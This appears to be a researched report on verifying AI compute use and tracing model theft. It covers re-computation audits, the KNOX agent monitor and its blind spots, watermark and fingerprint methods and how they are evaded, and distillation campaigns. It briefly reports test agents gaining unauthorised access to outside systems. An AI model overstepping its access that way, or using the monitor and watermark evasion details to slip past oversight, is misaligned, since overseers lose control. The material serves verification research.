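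Eliminating the rounding differences would stop the attacker from hiding anything in them. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that a verifier can reproduce answers on Nvidia chips exactly, without slowing the service, if the software avoids certain operations whose order is unpredictable. The company has to record the chip model, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the work between chips, and usually how many requests the chips were processing together. Only the last item changes from moment to moment, and it is a single number. The alternative is to calculate with more digits. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) found that doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits made the errors 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, but few companies would want to run a whole service that way.

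### Pass or fail

So far the developer has been checking its own servers for intruders. A government that suspects the developer, or a rival country, can't rely on the developer's own checks, and the developer won't let it read the traffic. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a way around this. He works at MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty, and published the plan as a working draft to invite criticism. It would work roughly like this:

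1. Glass splitters copy the light in every fibre that carries traffic in or out of a group of AI servers. They contain no electronics, so both sides can inspect them under a microscope.
2. A simple device that nobody can reprogram computes hashes of the copied traffic. Only the hashes go to the verifier. The operator of the data centre receives the same signal, recomputes the hashes and confirms that nothing else is leaving.
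3. The operator stores the traffic itself and keeps a list of what it was, for instance which hashes belong to an answer and which to a file download.
4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The operator takes the matching data, and the details needed to repeat the calculation, to a sealed room inside the data centre.
5. The room holds at least three separate computers, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each checks the data against the hashes, re-runs the model and compares the result with the recorded answer.
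6. If all three agree, the verifier learns that the sample passed. If it failed, the computers can name the suspicious hashes and nothing more.

The three computers can leave the heavy calculation to ordinary, untrusted AI chips. They give these chips the question but not the recorded answer, so a rigged chip can't just copy it.

If the operator can't produce the data for a hash, it fails the check. A mismatch may mean cheating, a false record or a faulty chip, so the two sides need an agreed way to investigate before anyone makes an accusation. If the three computers disagree, no result leaves the room. The verifier could abuse this, because a fault it deliberately causes reveals one bit of information. Cankaya therefore wants the operator to be able to object once the number of faults exceeds a limit.

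If 3,000 checks find no false answers, the formula used for re-running segments of training gives 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of the answers are false. For the example service, 0.1% of a day's traffic is 20 MB, and sending out the whole model at that rate would take over 140 years. This assumes that the checks detect every false answer they cover, so exact re-computation matters here too.

The splitters catch only what goes through the fibre. Radio signals and power lines can also carry data, and Cankaya thinks limiting these channels to less than about a kilobit per second, with filters, shielding and deliberate noise, is far more realistic than closing them completely. That limit is enough to protect the weights, since sending 1.05 TB at one kilobit per second would take 266 years. The sealed room needs much stricter protection, because it houses the verifier's computer alongside the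 operator's secrets, and even a few leaked bits could matter. The room may be as small as three racks, which makes stricter protection more feasible.

Where to put the splitters depends partly on connection speed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* predicts that tapping the connections of individual chips, which carry terabytes per second, would be very hard. Tapping servers' connections, which carry around 100 gigabytes per second, would be easier, but the verifier would see less. Cankaya would draw the boundary around a few hundred chips for a service that answers users. Training may need a boundary around the entire cluster, or taps on much faster internal lines.

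### What it would cost and what exists

Recomputing 3,000 of 10 million answers adds 0.03% to the work, or less if checking is faster than answering. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) notes that checking every answer would be pointless for a company that uses somebody else's machines to save computing, because it would have to redo all the work itself. The equipment and guards probably cost more than the recomputing. Cankaya's target is for the whole system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, but nobody has measured the actual cost.

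Zero-knowledge proofs, which could one day replace the sealed room, are the only part of his plan with measured resource requirements. The zkLLM system takes 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-weight model. One chip can produce about 108 proofs a day, so 3,000 a day would occupy 28 chips. Proofs for larger models take longer, and the proofs don't yet reproduce the rounding of real AI chips.

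Several parts of the main plan already exist. The German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp trading traffic, and about 100 American telecom providers have similar equipment for court-ordered wiretaps. Arms-control researchers have built sealed computers that examine a nuclear warhead's radiation and display only a yes or a no. Researchers at Rice University have built a network switch that removes hidden signals from the timing and headers of data packets. Cankaya demonstrated a working prototype of the re-computation on a model with 4 billion weights, but hasn't optimised it for speed.

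Nobody has combined these components into a complete system. Cankaya knows of no commercial device that hashes traffic at the required speed, and the Rice switch is reprogrammable, which a suspicious rival would not accept. Engineers are still testing whether glass splitters work reliably on the fastest lines. The draft also leaves open how to power the devices safely and how to send an alarm that neither side can suppress. These look more like engineering problems than scientific ones, but hostile experts haven't yet tried to break the complete system, which is when serious faults in security equipment tend to appear.

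### Watching agents instead of traffic

A re-computed answer can match the record and still be part of a forbidden activity. This matters more for AI agents, models that use tools such as e-mail or a command line, because they have legitimate reasons to send data out. Network limits around agents have already failed. In 2026, for example, agents that OpenAI was testing gained unauthorised access to outside systems.

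*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) describes a prototype that checks each action before it happens. It runs on an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 in a protected mode that encrypts the memory and can sign a statement of which code is running. For each request, one model lists the expected tool calls. A monitor blocks any action that isn't on the list and records each decision in a chained log. Several regulators can check the signed log without seeing the weights.

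In tests with simulated tools and models of 8 to 14 billion weights, the monitor blocked every tool call that wasn't on the list of permitted calls. On its own, it stopped only 74% of forbidden operating-system operations, because some happen inside a tool, where it can't detect them. Adding limits in the operating system raised the figure to 100%. Judging whether a disclosure broke European or American privacy law was harder because it requires another language model. This second model blocked 82% to 100% of unlawful disclosures and wrongly blocked 4% to 10% of lawful ones, depending on which model acted as the agent.

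The checks added less than 1% to the running time, not counting the protected mode, which Duddu and colleagues estimate adds under 7%, based on earlier measurements. KNOX is therefore much closer to practical use than Cankaya's system, but it requires more trust, both in Intel and Nvidia and in the machine's owner, because the design doesn't protect against physical attacks by the owner. A government might accept these conditions from a domestic company, but China would be unlikely to accept them from an American one.

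### The users' conversations

All the re-computation schemes need a record of what people asked the model. Under Cankaya's plan, the conversations never leave the data centre, even in encrypted form, and the verifier normally sees only hashes. But the verifier's computer in the sealed room reads the sampled conversations, and the operator has to keep all the others in case the verifier asks for them. Many users would expect a company to delete such records, and a thief may try to steal them or a court may demand them.

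A short retention period would reduce the risk, but Cankaya wants verifiers to be able to go back to old records with better software, because a cheater can't predict what future software will find. Storage isn't the problem, since thirty days of answers from the example service come to 600 GB. The two sides would have to agree on a period, and it would be reasonable to tell users what it is. The operator could keep the hashes after deleting the conversations, but nobody could then check the hashes.

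Re-computation also doesn't reveal what a customer does with an answer. If a customer buys a million genuine answers to train a rival model, every one of them will pass the verifier's checks.

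## Signatures, watermarks and fingerprints for identifying a model

Once a copy of a model has left the data centre, a verifier can only try to recognise it if it turns up elsewhere. A hash identifies only an unaltered file, but watermarks and fingerprints can often identify an altered copy too, with some risk of error.

| Tag | What the developer adds | What the verifier needs | Works on an altered copy? |
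|---|---|---|---|
| Signed hash | A signature that travels with the file | The file and the developer's public key | No |
| Watermark | A secret pattern or a secret reply | The secret, plus the suspect's weights or a way to question it | Often |
| Fingerprint | Nothing | Data on the original, plus the suspect's weights or answers | Often |

### Signing the file

A digital signature uses a pair of matching keys. The developer keeps one private and publishes the other. When a model is finished, the developer computes the hash of the weights, uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature, and sends the signature with the file. Any recipient can recompute the hash and check the signature against it with the public key. Nobody can produce a valid signature for a different file without the private key.

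The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a tool for signing models in April 2025. Since a model usually consists of many files, the tool lists the hash of each one and signs the list.

A cloud company that receives a signed model file can use the signature to confirm that the file is the declared model and that nobody planted a backdoor in it on the way. A hash in the register would prove the same thing, but the recipient may have no access to the register. The signature doesn't show whether the licence allows the company to have the file.

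Someone who steals a signed model can delete the signature, because the model runs just as well without it. A missing signature therefore matters only where someone requires one. Licensed data centres, for example, could refuse to load unsigned models. They would also have to check that the signing key belongs to a registered developer, because a thief could sign the stolen file with their own key.

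### Hiding a pattern in the weights

A watermark doesn't have to travel beside the file. In *Second Key Update*, an interim edition of the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) list patterns in the weights among the ways to track openly released models. A simplified version works like this:

1. The developer picks a million weights at random and secretly assigns each one a plus or a minus.
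2. It nudges every chosen weight up or down according to its sign, by 1% of the typical spread of the weights.
3. To test a suspect file, the verifier looks up the same million weights, adds those with a plus and subtracts those with a minus.

In an unmarked model, the additions and subtractions nearly cancel. In a marked one, the nudges all push the total the same way. Measured in standard deviations, the expected score is

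z = (nudge ÷ spread) × √N = 0.01 × √1,000,000 = 10

where N is the number of chosen weights. An unmarked model has only about one chance in 30,000 of scoring 4 or more, and practically none of scoring 10.

Fine-tuning changes the weights, but there is no reason for the changes to follow the secret pattern. Even if it added random changes as large as the spread of the weights, the expected score would fall only to about 7. Merging, in which people average the weights of two or more related models to try to combine their abilities, lowers the score more. A half-and-half merge with an unmarked relative halves the nudge and brings the score down to about 5.

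This test requires the suspect model's weights, so it does not work on a model offered only through a website. For other watermarks, the developer chooses secret questions and trains or edits the model to give a particular reply to each. The verifier then asks the suspect model those questions. Papers on this method usually call these watermarks fingerprints, although the developer adds them on purpose.

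Planted replies survive ordinary changes fairly well. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that its marks still worked after compression, and that most models kept them after fine-tuning on a public dataset of either general instructions or medical conversations. *EverTracer* (2025) tested marks in Meta's Llama 2 after pruning, which removed 5% to 20% of the weights, depending on the technique. It also reports that its marks survived merging better than those of rival methods.

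Merging remains a weakness, though. *FPEdit* (2025) found that fewer marks survived as the share of an unmarked model in the merge increased. It also found that meaningless strings of characters make poor secret questions, because a simple filter can spot them. Its questions are in natural language, so an ordinary user might ask one by accident, but the false-alarm rate in its tests was 0% on every model.

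The developer must commit to its secret pattern before the dispute starts. Otherwise, anyone with the model's weights can write down a pattern of pluses and minuses that matches which weights are high and which are low, and claim to have planted it. To rule this out, the developer could deposit a sealed copy of its pattern with the register when it declares the model.

### Comparing the weights themselves

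Fingerprints also work for models whose developers never planted anything. One of the simplest comes from Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*. A language model consists of a stack of layers, and each layer contains four large tables of weights for attention, the mechanism by which the model relates the words of a text to each other. The test has four steps:

1. Compute the standard deviation of the weights in each of the four tables, for every layer.
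2. Plot the results from the first layer to the last, which gives four curves per model.
3. Rescale every curve to the same average and spread, so that only its shape matters.
4. Calculate the correlation between the matching curves of two models. (If one model has more layers, stretch the shorter curve.)

A correlation near 1 between two models' curves suggests that the models have a common origin. The verifier needs both models' weights but doesn't have to run either model. Yoon and colleagues found that NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B had almost the same curves as the Meta model that NVIDIA fine-tuned to make it. They don't claim the method is reliable for models with fewer than a billion weights, where chance affects the curves more.

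*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) combines this test with three others in a public tool. One of the others compares the weights directly. The tool reads blocks of them from positions that depend only on the layer, the type of table and its size, so it reads the same places in any two models of the same shape. For a model with 7 billion weights, it downloads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of 15 gigabytes and takes about two minutes. Mistral 7B and a copy compressed to about four bits per weight had a similarity of 0.998, where 1 means identical. The compressed copy's similarity to an unrelated model of the same shape was 0.003.

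The stored fingerprint takes up about 1.5 megabytes, so a regulator could keep one with each register entry. This could help because most licensed models would be secret, and the regulator couldn't download the originals for comparison. An inspector would have to compute the fingerprint on site from a file with the declared hash. Otherwise, a dishonest licensee could hand in the fingerprint of another model.

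Merging is roughly a weighted average, so the sampled weights of a merged model are roughly the same weighted average of its parents' samples. Bin Adil and Aamir use this to estimate each parent's share. The published recipe for a model called Monarch-7B has three parents with shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the tool recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291 from the fingerprints alone. The tool still didn't certify Monarch-7B as a merge, because two of the parents were too similar and the merging technique had added a lot of noise. It also needs a list of possible parents. If the true parent is missing from the list, the shares it calculates describe more distant ancestors.

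### A family resemblance without a direction

Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, give their result as a probability. They compare the two models' embeddings, the tables that turn each token into a list of n numbers. They look for the rotation that best maps one table onto the other. For relatives, this rotation is usually close to no rotation at all, or to a simple reordering of the columns. For unrelated models, it looks random. If c measures how close it comes to a reordering, with n as the maximum, the probability of such a match by chance is at most about

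p = n! × e^(−c²/2)

where n! allows for all the reorderings that the test tries.

The test was tried on a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family after its embeddings had been replaced with new ones, trained with a different vocabulary. After 1.6 billion tokens of training, the result was not significant. After 12 billion tokens, n was 896 and c was 325.9, which gives a probability of about 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶. Training alongside the other weights, which were inherited from the original model, had evidently returned the new embeddings to the old arrangement.

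Adding random noise didn't hide a model's origin either. With noise as large as the weights, a Llama model's accuracy on a knowledge test fell from 54% to 26%, about what guessing would achieve, but c was still 99% of its maximum.

Such tiny probabilities rule out coincidence, but they don't prove theft. Zhang and Goldstein trained four small models from two random starting points on two datasets. Models matched if they shared a starting point, even with different data, but not if they shared only the data. The test therefore detects a shared starting point, so two models trained honestly from the same random seed would appear related. Deriving the seed from the training data, as in the transcript scheme by Choi and colleagues, would avoid this.

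The test also doesn't show which of two related models came first. If a company accuses a rival of theft, the rival can make the same accusation using the same results. The verifier therefore needs dated evidence of which model came first, such as a hash that one company deposited in the register before the other company's model existed.

### Measured detection rates

Zhang and Goldstein compared five weight-based or internal tests on LeaFBench, a public benchmark. The table gives the share of related models that each test detected while wrongly flagging 1% of unrelated ones.

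| Test | What it compares | Relatives detected |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How the model's training signals react to changed inputs | 37.4% |
| REEF | Internal activity on the same texts | 63.4% |
| HuRef | Directions of the weights | 94.3% |
| Yoon and colleagues | Spread of the weights by layer | 99.2% |
| Zhang and Goldstein | Rotation between the embeddings | 100% |

The researchers who developed the best-scoring test also ran the comparison, and they acknowledge that the benchmark lacks some difficult cases, such as pruned models. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) tested HuRef on models pruned from Llama 2, some of which had been trained further. One of HuRef's two measures showed almost no similarity to Llama 2, and the other stayed below 0.58. The paper's own method gave a similarity close to 1 for every fine-tuned model tested. *SELF* (2025) likewise found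 that HuRef missed some heavily fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, while SELF's own test recognised the fine-tuned, pruned and merged models.

Several newer papers report perfect scores for their tests. *AWM* (Zeng, 2026) reports no mistakes on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs of models, with each comparison taking less than 30 seconds on an ordinary graphics card. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool identified the right parent for all 13 models in its main test and raised no false alarms on 107 unrelated pairs.

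These samples are too small for a regulator. If a test has a false-alarm rate of q, the chance of seeing no false alarm in 107 independent pairs is (1 − q)¹⁰⁷. That chance is still 5% when q is 2.8%, so 107 clean results can't rule out a rate of nearly 3%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 independent pairs with no false alarms. The true requirement is higher because the same few models appear in many pairs, so the results aren't independent. Bin Adil and Aamir themselves say that finding no errors at this scale doesn't mean errors are impossible.

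Their tool also failed to match SOLAR-10.7B to the Mistral model it was built from, because the two had different numbers of layers. SOLAR's developers had stacked layers from the 32-layer Mistral model, repeating some to make 48, and trained the result further. Zhang and Goldstein's method, which can compare individual layers, correctly identified SOLAR as the first 24 layers of the Mistral model followed by its last 24. A regulator would therefore want to run several tests that fail in different cases.

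All these rates come from models whose makers had no reason to hide their origin. Bin Adil and Aamir say that a deliberate disguise can defeat three of their tool's four tests, and they cite published attacks on fingerprints that researchers had considered robust. They don't attempt to catch anyone willing to spend about as much as retraining would cost. Zhang and Goldstein also expect that some disguises could escape their method. The high detection rates are therefore good evidence that these methods can catch careless copying, but much weaker evidence that they can catch theft by a capable state.

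### Fingerprints from answers

If the suspect model is available only as an online service, the verifier can examine only its answers. An unusual skill can sometimes identify a model. In June 2024, developers in China accused the makers of Llama3-V of copying their model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Zhang and Goldstein describe a test that asked for the modern characters matching rare inscriptions on ancient Chinese oracle bones. A model that can read these inscriptions probably had the same unusual training or was derived from a model that did.

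*FLIPS* (Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues, 2026) presents a more systematic test for regulators. Two of the researchers work at PEReN, a French government office that supports digital regulators. The test involves prompting a model to write a random sequence of two words, such as "car" and "sun". Language models do this badly, and each model's sequences differ from random ones in their own way. The test computes 57 statistics from every sequence, such as how strongly each word depends on the ones before it, and a classifier compares them with those of known models.

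With 32 questions, one test identified the correct variant 77% of the time among 237 variants of 25 open models, compared with at most 33% for an earlier method. The variants differed in settings such as their instructions, degree of randomness or compression. Most lineage tests are designed to ignore such differences because a thief could easily change them. But a regulator may want to know whether the service on sale is the same version it audited, with the safeguards still in place.

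The test was much worse at recognising a variant it had never seen. When 10% of the variants were new, it detected 41% of the new ones, and only 23% of its "unknown" verdicts were right. In a batch of 1,000 variants, that would mean 41 correct "unknown" verdicts and about 137 wrong ones. The test also assumes that the service answers honestly and doesn't try to detect the test.

### A different mark for each recipient

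A fingerprint can show which model leaked, but to find out whose copy it was, the developer has to give each recipient a slightly different version. In the example with a million nudged weights, each recipient's copy would get its own random pattern of pluses and minuses. The verifier would then calculate a score for every recipient. The source of the leak should score around 10 and everyone else around 0. With 100 recipients, the chance that any innocent one scores 4 or more is about 0.3%.

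Every marked copy also has its own hash, which the register would have to list. If a leaker posts the file unchanged, the hash alone identifies the copy, so the watermark is needed only if someone has altered the file.

Recipients might also combine their copies to weaken the marks. If c of them average their weights, each one's mark shrinks to 1/c of its strength, and the expected score falls to 10/c. Two colluders would each score about 5, which is still suspicious, but five would each score about 2, too low to stand out. Since the score grows with the square root of the number of marked weights, the developer must mark c² times as many to get back to 10. That means 25 million weights for five colluders and 100 million for ten, a small share of a model with a trillion weights.

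Colluders can do more than average, because any place where their copies differ must contain part of a mark. The mathematician Gábor Tardos published codes in 2003 that work even if the colluders mix their copies as they like in those places. They can't see the parts of the code that all their copies share, so the mixture keeps resembling its sources. The code needs a length of about

m = 100 × c² × ln(n/ε)

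bits, where c is the largest number of colluders it must withstand, n the number of recipients and ε the accepted chance of accusing an innocent one. For 100 recipients and a chance of 1 in 1,000, this gives about 4,600 bits for two colluders, 29,000 for five and 115,000 for ten. Later codes are considerably shorter, but Tardos proved that the length must grow with the square of the number of colluders.

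The developer also has to hide each bit so that it survives fine-tuning. If each bit takes a million weights, the code for ten colluders uses 115 billion weights, over a tenth of a trillion-weight model. Planning for two or three colluders and keeping the list of recipients short is probably more realistic.

In January 2024, an employee of a Mistral customer leaked Miqu, a watermarked Mistral model. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the watermark on X and described the model as a compressed version of an old one. He didn't explain how the watermark worked, whether it differed between customers, or whether it had helped Mistral trace the leak to this customer. The case is evidence that Mistral used watermarks with its customers, but not that they were effective in tracing leaks.

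Mensch also said Mistral had made the model by retraining Llama 2. A lineage test against public models would therefore have identified Meta as the origin. Only someone with Mistral's fingerprint or secret pattern could have traced the weights to Mistral.

A customer whose mark turns up in a leaked file can argue that the developer made all the copies and could have leaked this one. The developer might even do so to get rid of a customer. The regulator could reduce this risk by having an inspector watch the marking and requiring the developer to keep no copy of the marked version. If an insider at the developer steals the unmarked original, the leaked file will carry no recipient's mark.

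### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

On 30 June 2025, the Chinese company Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-parameter model, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted on GitHub the paper in which Yoon and colleagues accused Huawei of building the model by "upcycling" Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5-14B. Upcycling means enlarging an existing model and training it further instead of starting from scratch.

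The main evidence was the correlation between the two models' curves, which was 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973 for the four attention tables, an average of 0.927. Most pairs among the twelve models compared had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. Yoon and colleagues also found similar patterns in another part of the two networks and showed that the curves persist after upcycling in a documented case within the Qwen family. zhangxinyue (2025), writing for TMTPost, mentions another clue, a notice in Huawei's code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group".

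Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation the next day. The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025) quotes the lab's statement that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". According to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*, the lab said it had trained the model from scratch on Huawei's own Ascend chips. It acknowledged that some of the code followed common open-source practice, but said it had licensed and labelled those parts properly.

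The copyright notice is weak evidence, since a company can reuse Qwen's code without reusing its weights. The correlation is stronger evidence, but twelve models make only 66 pairs, which is too few to establish how often unrelated models reach 0.927. Correlations within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, so no clear threshold separates related models from unrelated ones. Neighbouring layers also tend to have similar values, and two curves with the same general trend can correlate strongly without a common origin. The paper is also inconsistent about the amount of Pangu's training, giving it as 13 trillion tokens in one place and 15 trillion in another.

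It was also hard to tell who was behind the accusation. The paper lists six names, but zhangxinyue describes an unnamed author who claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. The analysis later disappeared from GitHub. *Huawei defends AI models as home-grown after whistle-blowers raise red flags*, published in the South China Morning Post, includes a disclosure that Alibaba owns the newspaper.

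Outsiders have not settled the dispute. A February 2026 version of Zhang and Goldstein's paper still listed Pangu among models "of unclear origin". Bin Adil and Aamir say they built their tool partly because people argued for days about the 0.927 figure before anyone showed what was normal for unrelated models.

Huawei's training records would have been the best evidence. If Huawei had kept the random starting weights and early checkpoints, an independent auditor could have rerun part of the training to check whether the model started from scratch. A training licence that required a transcript would have made this possible. The dispute was more about credit and honesty than theft, because Alibaba had released Qwen2.5-14B under a licence that allows others to build on it. A regulator would face the same difficulty, with much higher stakes, if the smaller model were secret.

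### Two million models and five thefts

In the Pangu case, somebody already had a suspicion, but a regulator might want to screen every public model for stolen copies. Bin Adil and Aamir count 2.9 million repositories on Hugging Face in July 2026 and cite a finding that more than 60% of models there have no parent model listed. At two minutes per model, screening 2 million models would take one computer more than seven years, or a hundred computers four weeks. Larger models would take longer.

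The bigger difficulty is false alarms. Suppose that 5 of the 2 million models are altered copies of a licensed model, and that the test detects 90% of such copies and raises a false alarm for 1 in 10,000 of the others. Then

true alarms = 5 × 0.9 = 4.5

false alarms = 2,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 200

share of alarms that are right = 4.5 ÷ 204.5 ≈ 2.2%

About 98% of the flagged models would be unrelated to the licensed model, even though the test wrongly flags only one unrelated model in 10,000. If the regulator screens for 100 licensed models instead of one, with the same false-alarm rate for each comparison, it will get about 20,000 false alarms.

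Making the test more sensitive hardly helps, because even perfect detection would add only half a true alarm. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 440,000 for half of the alarms to be true. Zhang and Goldstein report far smaller probabilities, but these depend on an assumption about how unrelated models behave that nobody has tested on millions of real models.

A second test can remove most of the false alarms if it fails for different reasons than the first. If it also detects 90% of the copies and wrongly confirms 1% of the false alarms, about 4 true alarms and 2 false ones remain, so two in three are right. A secret question that the developer planted would make a good second test. Another comparison of the same weights might not, because it could fail for the same reasons as the first.

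### From an alarm to an accusation

An alarm should therefore start an investigation that begins by looking for a lawful explanation. If the licensed model itself came from an open one, thousands of legitimate related models will match it. These matches are correct, so a more precise test would not remove them. The regulator could quickly resolve many of these alarms using the register's parent field. A developer may also have a contract that permits it to use the licensed model.

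If no such explanation is found, the regulator can compare the complete files in a secure room and look for any recipient's mark. It can also ask the suspected company for its training transcript and rerun a few segments. Dated hashes can establish which model existed first, and the access and traffic logs from the licensed sites may show when a copy left. The company should be able to see the evidence and have its own expert repeat the test. Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation worse than a missed copy, and their tool reports only that the weights are "statistically consistent with derivation" from another model.

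The person who posts a stolen model may not be the one who stole it. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models are often modified and redistributed many times, frequently across several countries. An uploader may have downloaded the stolen weights in good faith after someone else had given them a false name and mixed them with other weights.

Signatures, watermarks and fingerprints can identify a stolen model only if someone can examine the suspected copy. A thief who runs the model on private machines for private purposes never has to publish its weights or let outsiders query it, so nobody can screen that copy, however good the watermark is. An inspector might find it during a data centre visit, or an employee might report it, but on an undeclared server it could run for years. Searching private computers more widely would find more copies, but Bengio and colleagues warn that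 overly broad monitoring could also put legitimate research and ordinary users under surveillance.

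## Copying a model's abilities through its answers

A developer can copy some of a model's abilities without its weights by training a new model on the original's answers. In 2026, Anthropic and three US government agencies between them accused eight Chinese companies of doing this on a very large scale.

### How distillation works

The model that supplies the answers is called the teacher, and the new model the student. A typical campaign has four steps:

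1. The student's developer writes questions that exercise the ability it wants, such as repairing a program.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, with as much of the teacher's reasoning as it can get.
3. It discards the bad answers, for instance by running the code to see whether it works.
4. It fine-tunes the student to predict the remaining answers, token by token.

The fine-tuning reduces the loss

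L = −(1/n) × Σ log p(tᵢ)

where n is the number of tokens in an answer and p(tᵢ) the probability that the student gave to the teacher's i-th token, having seen the question and the earlier tokens. The loss is zero only if the student would have predicted every token with certainty. After enough examples, the student also tends to handle new questions of the same kind as the teacher would.

The reasoning is the most valuable part of the teacher's answer. A student model can learn a method from two pages of working on a mathematical problem, but it learns little from the final number alone. The teacher can also grade the student's own attempts so that reinforcement learning can reward the good ones. The student's developer then collects mostly scores and hardly any text.

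Developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, and this is uncontroversial. Distillation becomes diversion when the licence doesn't allow the student model's owner to have the original model's abilities.

The tools described so far are little use against this kind of copying. The register still lists every copy correctly, the student model's hash matches nothing, and lineage tests detect a shared starting point, not shared training data. The answers are genuine and leave the data centre because the company sells them.

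### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI has complained about distillation since early 2025. In February 2026, Google's threat researchers described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts intended to make Gemini write out its reasoning. Later that month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) of conducting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

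Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used resellers that route requests through networks of fake accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts averages about 670 per account, which a busy programmer could reach through ordinary use.

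Anthropic therefore looked for accounts that behaved alike. It says that DeepSeek's accounts sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times and shared payment methods, and that it traced them to specific researchers through request metadata. Metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

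Anthropic's *Countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes further campaigns by seven Chinese developers. It gives totals for five of them:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed | Main method reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May–July | Over 151 million | A fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning |
| Moonshot AI | May–July | Over 23 million | Passing its own customers' requests to Claude |
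| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Passing on requests from selected customers |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Cleaning and grading captured reasoning |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Replaying its users' conversations through Claude |

Customers of Moonshot and DeepSeek thought they were using those companies' models and received Claude's answers instead. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six per account per day. No limit on individual accounts would catch that. A limit on total traffic wouldn't have caught Alibaba either. At 2 kB per answer, 151 million answers come to 302 GB, about 3.3 GB a day over three months. (Answers to programming tasks can be much longer, but so can those that ordinary customers receive.)

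The other two companies are even harder to trace. SenseTime allegedly bought transcripts from data vendors, who had collected them from people using Claude through intermediaries, so it could have trained on them without opening an account. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up a reselling service through a shell company to collect the exchanges of the service's users.

OpenAI published its own account on 30 September. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports that OpenAI found related activity across more than 15,000 users and attributed a core cluster to people linked to Moonshot.

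### Replies and doubts

Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK. The Straits Times reported in *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* that Z.ai did not immediately answer a request for comment on later accusations.

The accusers haven't published the server logs and account records behind their claims, so outsiders have to take the attribution on trust. The accusers also compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic uses the episode to argue for stricter limits on selling chips to China. These interests don't make the accusations false, and the level of detail makes the accusations more credible.

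It is also unclear how much the accused companies gained. Most of the exchanges attributed to Zhipu were for cleaning material it had already collected, and Anthropic knows only that Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of the exchanges it relayed. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these companies harvested, and that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the harvested answers barely touch on those subjects. The report gives no figures for either finding, but if the second is right, a licensee can't prevent this just by filtering out answers about pathogens.

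The evidence for newer claims is weaker. The Information, a technology news site, reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for their latest models. IBTimes UK points out that the report is based on anonymous sources, and that similar answers alone don't prove one model learned from another. Two models may give similar answers because both learned from the same web pages, some of which contain chatbots' answers.

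The alleged offence is mainly a breach of the companies' terms of service. A licence to train could turn it into a regulatory matter by requiring applicants to say where their training data came from.

### Warnings from Washington

The US government sided with the companies in September 2026, when the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies say that six Chinese companies extracted billions of tokens from American models, likely with the Chinese government's awareness, and call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, discusses the practice in the context of China's growing shortage of computing power under export controls.

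The advisory is not fully independent evidence. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had strongly championed the investigation. The advisory also contains errors. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but DeepSeek can't have used them for R1, which came out in January 2025, months before GPT-5 (August) and Sonnet 4.5 (September). DeepSeek might instead have used them for later models. The models that Moonshot allegedly distilled include gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had released openly for anyone to run.

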